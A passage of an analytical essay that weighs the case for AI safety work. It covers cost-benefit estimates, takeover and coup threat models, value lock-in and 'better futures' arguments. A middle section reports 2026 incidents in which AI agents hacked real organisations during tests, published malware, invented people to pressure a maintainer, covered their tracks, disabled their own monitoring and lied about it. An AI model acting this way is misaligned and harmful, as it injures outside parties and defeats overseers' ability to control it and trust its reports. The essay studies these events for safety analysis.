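If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a 1% risk of extinction in the near future means 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as the Second World War caused. Work that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. Even if that work cost $32 billion, it would save lives at $4,000 each, the same as bednets.

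How much AI safety work benefits people alive today depends on when the danger comes and how large the risk is. If the risk were concentrated in the 2090s, most of them would have died of other causes by then. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption of a 0.1% risk, spending $100 on AI safety saves 0.008 lives among people alive today, a third as many as spending it on bednets. If the risk is 1% and the same money still removes the same fraction of it, the figure rises to 0.08, about three times as many as bednets.

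In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case with the methods American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85% over a decade. The average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during that decade would be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

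They then consider a ten-year package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing a death is $7 million, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it for ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate they consider, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The benefits exceed the costs even on these cautious assumptions, and are over twenty times the costs on the assumptions they find more reasonable.

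The argument is again weakest on how much the work would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley call a reduction of 0.1 percentage points a low bar, but they have no measurement of the effect. AI work alone would need a much smaller reduction to justify its cost, which they estimate at up to $10 billion of the package. If each 0.1-point reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe is worth $646 billion, the AI work would pay for itself by lowering that risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000.

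The case for governments spending much more on AI safety therefore does not depend on longtermism, provided that the risk is not tiny and the work does some good. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, and that only the cost-benefit policy could keep the support of voters. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for very small reductions in risk.

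The most extreme conclusions don't follow if we count only people alive today. Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and valued a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. If we count only people alive today, the same reduction is worth about 80 lives, which would justify spending $320,000 if bednets save a life for $4,000. A government also couldn't easily justify building underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, because these would do little for most people now living. Shulman and Thornley still think governments should build such refuges if voters are willing to pay for them out of concern for later generations.

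Someone who counts only people alive today also has less reason to single out extinction. For them, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as his war that kills everyone, and nearly as important to prevent. They must also count people who die waiting for medicines that AI could have brought sooner, a harm of delay that Bostrom examined in papers from 2003 and 2026.

The two approaches differ most over catastrophes that kill nobody. If an AI system took permanent control and kept everyone comfortable, people alive today would lose their say over the future for the rest of their lives. A longtermist would also count the same loss for every later generation.

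## How unsafe AI could do permanent damage

The third premise of the safety argument is that unsafe AI could destroy the value of the long-term future or permanently reduce it. For this to be true, AI must be able to fail badly in a way that people cannot undo. An AI takeover, for example, would harm every later generation only if nobody could ever reverse it.

AI could do permanent damage in four main ways: human extinction, takeover by misaligned AI, a gradual loss of human influence, and a small group seizing power with AI's help. These could overlap, since an AI system that took control might also kill everyone. But each would come about through a different series of events, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

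### Extinction

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, traces the danger of extinction to scientific discovery. In his account, superintelligent AI speeds up science, and the deadly discoveries that follow include a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap technology that could end humanity. Somebody then uses it before anyone has a defence. This could happen even if the AI always obeyed its users, though Nielsen also counts a rogue AI as a recipe for ruin.

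Scientists have missed deadly possibilities before. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A few years earlier, physicists had correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Nielsen adds that defences tend to come more slowly than discoveries because they often require changes across society. By 2014, for example, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

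The weakest part of this chain is the recipe, which may not exist. Nielsen finds it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would discover one, but grants that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their professional background. Nuclear weapons are destructive enough to come close, but their materials are hard to get. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, some on remote islands, so extinction would probably require something that kept killing after civilisation collapsed.

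### Takeover by misaligned AI

A takeover would begin in training, when an AI system develops goals that its developer never intended. Tests would miss the problem, perhaps because the system behaves well whenever it detects a test. The developer and its customers would then run many copies with access to software, money and laboratories. The copies would act together to gather resources and prevent people from switching them off, until no government could stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI consider this so likely that they want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

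The most doubtful step is the one from misbehaviour on a single task to a lasting goal that many copies share. Control over people and resources helps with almost any long-term goal, so a capable system with such a goal might seek power. But a system that aims only to finish a short programming job would gain little from power. Nobody knows how often training will produce goals that outlast a task. The copies would also have to hide their plans from everyone who monitors them, including other AI systems.

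### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, companies employ fewer people, and governments raise more of their money from AI companies and less from taxes on wages. Strikes and refusals to serve in the military become less effective. Institutions then pay less attention to what citizens want, and by the time most citizens object, they can no longer force institutions to respond.

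Some political scientists see a similar pattern in countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Norway, the obvious exception, was already a stable democracy when drillers struck oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. This route to permanent damage could most easily be stopped while citizens still have votes and bargaining power, because they can pass laws that keep people in charge. They might hesitate if they feared falling behind countries that let machines make decisions faster. The route therefore depends on fierce competition almost everywhere, with no treaty to restrain it.

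### Seizure of power by a few people

The fourth route is a coup carried out with AI, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but elite troops refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that did the work of soldiers, police and officials would not refuse if their makers had built them to obey the plotters.

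In this scenario, a few people gain control of the most capable AI systems, either openly, through their positions, or secretly, by building in loyalty to themselves. Armed forces and ministries come to rely on those systems. The group then uses the systems to take power, and afterwards to watch and suppress its opponents. None of this requires the AI to be misaligned. Most of the surveyed AI safety leaders wanted their field to work harder on this danger.

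The hardest step for the plotters would be gaining control of enough systems before anyone stopped them. The head of an AI company has no army, and a president with an army depends on suppliers and technicians who might notice a hidden loyalty and report it. Rival companies and states may also have AI that is nearly as good. Such a coup probably requires either a large technological lead or a government that has already removed most of the people able to object.

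### What AI systems did in 2026

In 2026, AI developers and a government institute published detailed accounts of models acting against instructions or against what their developers intended. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. A later search found a fourth incident. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected.

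The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave models internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the exercise, across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs.

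| Model and tester | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model, Anthropic | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Wrongly decided that it was using a replica of the whole internet, and stopped on realising its mistake |
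| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI | Submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval | Often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated |

Anthropic eventually concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about the consequences. It had at first believed the models' statements that nothing was real, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. If those statements were sincere, clearer test conditions would fix much of the problem. To test this, Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet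 was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to judge it to be real.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

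Agents have also misbehaved during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program to a new system, then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected.

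### How far these incidents are from the four routes

The incidents are closest to the takeover route and include several elements of it. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 deceived real people without being told to. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Anthropic had found no concealment or coordination in its own four incidents, so AISI's evidence is more worrying on both counts.

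The main thing missing for a takeover is a goal beyond the task. Anthropic found that its models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases when they tried to abandon them. AISI also judged that its agents had acted as they did to complete their tasks. None of AISI's agents tried to break out of its secure test environment, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the first alert. A takeover would require systems that keep pursuing power from one task to the next and can withstand an organised attempt to switch them off.

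The evidence about the other routes is much weaker. None of the incidents involved a technology that could kill everyone. The two OpenAI cases show on a small scale how oversight can disappear during routine work, which would also have to happen for humans to lose influence gradually. But in that route, people themselves choose to give up control over many years. Models with their safeguards off carried out attacks over 10 hours or more, which might encourage someone planning a coup, but that person would also need agents more reliable than one that attacks the wrong company.

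It is also hard to estimate from these cases how often such behavior occurs. The hacking tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary users get, and some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured so that the task seemed impossible without going outside its limits. But in some runs, the agent went outside the limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

### The case that people will notice and correct failures

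People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can read the same incidents as a success. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world and has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own changes, which include closer monitoring and requirements for the outside firms that run its tests. Developers also know how to fix a lack of monitoring, which Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American was the one failure the incidents had in common, though they otherwise had different causes.

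Newer models also behaved better in a simulated copy of one of the incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly this time, that the test was a simulation.

Aviation is the best precedent for learning from failure. After several Comet airliners, the first commercial jets, broke up in the air in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened their pressurised cabins. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold over the past 50 years. Nielsen explains that companies correct their mistakes quickly when customers are harmed at once and can see who caused it. Companies did much worse with asbestos and cigarettes, where the harm took decades to appear, and with air pollution,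 which harmed people other than their customers.

By that standard, correction should work well against clumsy misbehaviour by today's agents but badly against a gradual loss of influence, which involves no single accident to investigate. Even the clumsy cases were harder to notice than one would expect from the optimistic reading. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January that it had missed in an earlier search of about 141,000 records. It also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, but the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. General security software alerted AISI when it detected unusual traffic, and AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

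Still, most of these problems look fixable with time and effort. A failure is permanent only if it leaves nobody able to correct it. Extinction does that by definition, but a takeover, a coup or a slow loss of influence does it only if whoever ends up in control can stay there.

### How advanced AI could make lock-in possible

Every tyranny before AI has been at risk of ending because rulers die, their successors want different things, officials defect and neighbours invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change, making it feasible to keep a society's values fixed for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Karnofsky had relied on a similar claim in his "most important century" series. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said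 no in-depth report supported it. *AGI and Lock-In* argues the point much more fully, but claims only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely.

The first step is to record values exactly. Written rules do this poorly because later readers reinterpret them. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, when courts could still order whippings. With AGI, founders could store a mind alongside the rules, either an AI that shares their values or a digital copy of a human brain. When an unforeseen case arose, the institution could run the stored mind and ask it to decide.

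Next, the record has to survive. Computers can keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose that the file contains a billion bits, and that each bit in each copy has a one in a billion chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would collect about a million errors in a million years. With three copies and a yearly check, an error becomes permanent only if the same bit flips in two copies in the same year. The expected number of permanent errors per year is

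10^9 × 3 × (10^−9)^2 = 3 × 10^−9

or about 0.003 over a million years. With five copies, the expected number over a trillion years is only about 0.00001. The calculation assumes that errors strike each copy independently. It would not protect against a saboteur who altered every copy at once.

The last step is enforcement. AI systems could do the work of police, soldiers, judges and engineers, and unlike human officials they would not grow old or retire. They could check one another's work and replace any system that began to behave differently with a fresh copy of the original. They could also design new technology without changing the purpose it served. An institution with copies in many places could survive an earthquake or an asteroid impact that destroyed some of them.

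For an institution to use AGI to make itself permanent, several conditions have to hold. AGI has to be possible, and good enough to replace people in every job the institution depends on. Somebody has to want permanence and get the chance to impose it. The institution has to be strong enough to defeat every challenger, which Finnveden and colleagues think it could be if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Alignment also has to work very well, because the institution would not preserve its founders' values if the goals of its AI systems gradually changed. A misaligned AI system that had taken over would face the same problem when it built its successors.

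Better alignment techniques lower the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, but they also give a would-be dictator a more dependable police force. The same techniques could preserve a constitution that protected everyone's rights, so a locked-in future is not necessarily bad.

### Objections from competition, drift and outside shocks

Competition might break any lock-in, because a regime that spends heavily on control or forbids useful ideas should fall behind freer rivals, as the Soviet Union fell behind the West. This objection is strong while there are rivals, but much weaker against a world government or a group of powers that use jointly built AI to enforce a bargain among themselves. A regime could also keep its ultimate aims fixed while adopting any technology that served them, so rigid values need not hold back its industry. If people had settled distant planets before the lock-in began,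 a single power might never catch up with all of them.

Drift is harder to rule out than copying errors. Suppose founders from 2050 store copies of their minds, and in the year 50,000 the institution asks those minds whether a new kind of being should count as a citizen. Somebody first has to explain the history since 2050, and the answer may depend on how they explain it. The founders may also disagree with each other about a question none of them had considered. Perfectly preserving their minds doesn't guarantee consistent answers, though the minds would probably resist change far better than a written constitution.

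Outside shocks include natural disasters, an encounter with a more advanced alien civilisation, and undiscovered physics. Keeping copies in several star systems would protect an institution against most natural disasters. Nobody can estimate the other risks, and even tiny risks add up over long periods. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of failure no higher than about one in 10 million.

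No human institution has come close to lasting that long. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, stayed independent until 2006, when debts ended its independence. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years. Both are rare survivors, since almost every company and state of their age has disappeared. Even an institution with only a one in 2,000 chance of ending each year would have less than a 1% chance of surviving for 10,000 years and practically none of surviving for a million.

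These institutions lasted partly by changing. In 1832 Pope Gregory XVI condemned liberty of conscience as absurd, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom. Japan's imperial house has kept its throne for about 1,500 years, but its emperors held little real power for much of that time, and in 1946 Emperor Hirohito publicly denied being divine. Long survival under one name is therefore weak evidence that values can last. Finnveden and colleagues can reply that these institutions all depended on people who aged, died and had to teach their replacements, and that AGI would change this. We can tell from the historical record that lock-in would be unprecedented, but not whether AI would make it possible.

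How long a lock-in would last matters a great deal to the safety argument. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million good years ahead, each of equal value. A 1,000-year tyranny would be a horror for everyone who lived under it but would remove only 0.1% of that future, while a 900,000-year tyranny would remove 90%. Lock-in supports the third premise in its full strength only if it could last for a large part of the time humanity has left.

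### Ord's estimate and a newer one

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI over the following hundred years at one in ten. He later explained the figure to 80,000 Hours as a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive within the century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He considered his estimates rough and thought any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

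Ord's one-in-ten estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because he made it before large language models were in wide use and before any of the 2026 incidents. In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% over only three years of development at full speed. Ord's estimate, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 0.3% for any three years, so the two men seem to disagree widely.

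Most of that gap comes from timing. Ord's 20% applies once AI more intelligent than humanity exists, and Christiano's 50% assumes a race that could produce such AI almost immediately. On that basis, Christiano's estimate is two and a half times Ord's, which is within the margin of error Ord allowed. But Ord's estimate covers only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, while Christiano's covers any takeover. If people had a 40% chance of never regaining control after a takeover, Christiano's estimate would imply a 20% chance of permanent loss.

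## Whether safety is enough, and what beneficial use adds

Humanity could avoid every AI catastrophe and still end up with a poor future. Obedient AI systems could run factory farms for billions more animals, or make a few families immensely rich while most people gained little. This is consistent with the safety claim, which is that safety is necessary for a good future but not sufficient. How much beneficial use matters beyond safety depends on how good the future would be if nothing went catastrophically wrong.

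### Surviving and flourishing

William MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Hilary Greaves, and the economist Philip Trammell set out a simple model of this question in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Let *S* be the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the value of its future, and let *F* be the expected value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is then roughly

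*S* × *F*

Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means the person making the estimate sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better future.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future after survival the best feasible one, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

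The ratio falls quickly if the surviving future is better than MacAskill expects. The table keeps *S* at 0.8.

| *F* | Value now | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

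The two gains are equal when *S* equals *F*. Otherwise, the larger gain comes from whichever is further from its maximum. Someone who put the chance of survival at only 50% would get a ratio of 9 if *F* = 0.1 and a ratio of 1 if *F* = 0.5.

MacAskill and Trammell define catastrophe narrowly, as a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A comfortable but permanent dictatorship worth 1% of the best feasible future would count as survival with a low *F*, although it would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. So some of the work they count as improving flourishing, such as preventing a seizure of power, is work that people concerned with safety already want done.

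In the model, safety would also be nearly enough if almost every future in which humanity survives were close to the best. Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which makes reducing existential risk the overwhelming priority for anyone trying to improve the long-term future, would then be good advice. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi reply that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed in ways that lead to many outcomes between existential catastrophe and the best future.

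### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

The case for a low *F* comes mainly from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least half. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large, if the crew can navigate, or if the ship can send out several boats. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of possible futures is that good.

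MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and at peace on a healthy, restored Earth where animals hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted with it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could still miss most of the good that was possible because of moral mistakes its inhabitants never notice. Most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong.

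We could make a similar mistake with digital minds in many ways. If they can have experiences and people own them like any other software, most of the minds in existence might have much worse lives than they could. If they get the vote instead, they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A civilisation could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. It might fill the galaxy with blissful machines when bliss is worth little without knowledge or friendship, or with rich, striving lives when only pleasure matters. Often no choice would be acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

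One such mistake could ruin the result if the value of the future is a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59. A future that scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1, even though its average score is 0.82. If each score is independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the expected value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03.

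Scale matters even more on some moral views. If twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who thinks that extra galaxies of happy people add little value will find a mostly great future much easier to achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views with a ceiling on value also make such a future hard to achieve. On one natural version, a future falls short of mostly great if as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to something bad. That result could equally be a reason to distrust this version of the view. They acknowledge in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that their own intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction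 within a few hundred years. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, but many readers will trust it more than the theories.

A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this example to introduce the question of whether future people would aim at the best future in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think society probably won't converge on the right values by default. They are more hopeful about trade between groups that want different things, but still expect the result to fall far short of the best future.

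### Viatopia

It would be foolish to start building the best future if nobody knows what it looks like, so MacAskill proposes *viatopia* instead. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a halfway stage at which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. MacAskill compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can see that a good education will keep many open.

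MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, the pursuit of a chosen ideal society, and with the philosopher Karl Popper's piecemeal approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias tend to horrify later readers. Piecemeal reform has a better record, but he doubts that it can guide choices such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

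MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. People should also have the means and motivation to reflect on their values, and society should make decisions in ways that let better arguments win over time. Safety is therefore one part of viatopia. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims are in tension, because a constitution that nobody could overturn would itself be a form of lock-in and might contain one of the mistakes he fears.

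### Objections to the comparison

Working on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of effort if nobody can do much about it. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. A single company can pay for alignment research, but decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems need laws and probably treaties. People may also oppose such laws out of self-interest, whereas hardly anyone wants to die in a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. They also guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival.

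Taken literally, these guesses make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable at the margin. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority, which suggests they put little weight on the figures. Their best evidence is that reducing the risk of AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate. Researchers can also start with small versions of the problem, such as which values to give today's models and who may mine asteroids. But new fields take years to develop. In August 2025 MacAskill and Trammell wrote that such work looked better if AGI was at least three years away, and sixteen months have passed since then.

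The figure of 36 also depends on comparing the world with an ideal. If the best feasible future is ten times as good as the one people should expect, *F* is 0.1 and the ratio is 36. If the expected future is the same but the best feasible one is only twice as good, *F* is 0.5 and the ratio is 4. Comparing actual policies doesn't require an ideal. When *S* is 0.8, removing all risk makes the expected future 25% better, and so does any policy that improves the future by 25% if humanity survives, whether *F* is 0.1 or 0.001. The ratio measures how much room there is for improvement, but a government needs to know how much improvement its policies can achieve.

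In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that comparing futures with the best one can make a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much sound barren, even though it could be far better than anything people have experienced. A reader there preferred to compare society to a ship already at sea. If the crew will probably never find the island that stands for the best future, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism implies, they might do better to improve the ship and head for calmer water nearby.

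Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* goes further, arguing that a theorist cannot work out the best future in advance. It draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people discover which lives are good by trying them. It criticizes MacAskill's later proposal that additional copies of similar lives add less and less value. He proposed this partly because, as *the saturation view* explains, many theories imply that the best possible future would consist almost entirely of copies of a few kinds of being. If the ideal can change that much between one essay and the next, an estimate of *F* is very fragile. The criticism applies much less to viatopia, because Mill's experiments in living would fit easily within it.

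The two factors may also depend on each other. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future would be worth 19% of the best. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and a surviving future would be worth 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and a 10% value, as in the original example. But 38 out of every 40 catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so anyone who prevents one has probably saved a future of low quality. Its expected value is

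0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Preventing a catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the simple model implies, which strengthens the case for work on flourishing. But dependence between *S* and *F* can also strengthen the case for safety work. A government that learned to coordinate on AI risk would probably get better at other collective decisions, so its safety work would raise both *S* and *F*.

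Carl Shulman, commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, argued that extreme fragility undermines the case for improving quality. If the future depends on a hundred independent factors, fixing one still leaves ninety-nine that may be wrong. Most of the value at stake is then in worlds where wisdom, wealth and bargaining reliably get things right, and the best way to help those worlds is to prevent a disaster, such as a dictatorship by a person or an AI system. MacAskill replied that the number of factors might be closer to five than a hundred, and agreed that people should act mainly on the assumption that broad moral agreement is possible. Moorhouse added that making the factors rise and fall together would help. In the five-factor example, the expected value is about 0.03 if the scores are independent but 0.17 if all five are always equal. Better institutions might have that effect,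 since they would help society with every question.

### What beneficial use requires

Many people who want AI to benefit humanity have never tried to estimate the value of the best feasible future. They start from problems they can already see, the most obvious being how income is divided. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then doubles output to 200, but machines do so much of the work that the workers' share falls to a quarter, or 50 units. A transfer of just over 10 units would leave workers better off than before, and owners would still have almost 140 units, up from 40. "We Must Act Now" proposes steering AI towards work that complements people, to avoid part of this problem. Solving the rest depends on whether workers have enough political power to obtain the transfer.

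Pope Leo XIV made the concentration of power a central theme of *Magnifica humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical on AI. According to Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, he holds that technology is not inherently evil but is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. On this view, a well-aligned AI system owned by three companies would carry its owners' priorities into every school and hospital that relied on it.

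Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI companies' rival proposals to the American government as a clash over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Containment makes misuse rarer but concentrates power. However, power can sometimes be shared without sharing the models. For example, a country could restrict access to a model that can design pathogens, let its elected parliament set the restrictions, and tax the profits for the public's benefit.

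Pope Leo set a further requirement when he addressed AI researchers at the Vatican on October 30, 2026. He said that whenever a decision affects people's lives or liberty, or involves using force, there must be "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. He also urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

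The Pope's demand for oversight still allows AI to do much of the work. A hospital could let a model propose diagnoses, provided that a doctor had the time and knowledge to reject them. A doctor who approved 200 an hour would have only 18 seconds for each, too little for real oversight. The Pope told the researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions able to put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

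The Pope also opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because it could obscure human responsibility, Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports. For instance, a company might blame a fraud on its legally independent AI agent. MacAskill and Moorhouse would consider it a possible moral catastrophe to refuse AI systems all rights if some of them have experiences that matter. The two concerns are partly compatible, because the law could protect AI systems from cruelty and still hold their owners liable for what they do, as most countries' laws do with dogs.

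### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders disagreed publicly in November 2026 about how much authority people should ever give to superintelligence. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said that some employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely and think that in many cases it should. Supporters of this idea argue that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

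Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. People who predict a handover may be trying to prevent one. Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that people who work on AI safety extremely commonly expect a handover, but that only some of them welcome it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he opposes letting AI govern and thinks no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". But he thinks giving AI more freedom is often clearly desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software,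 according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

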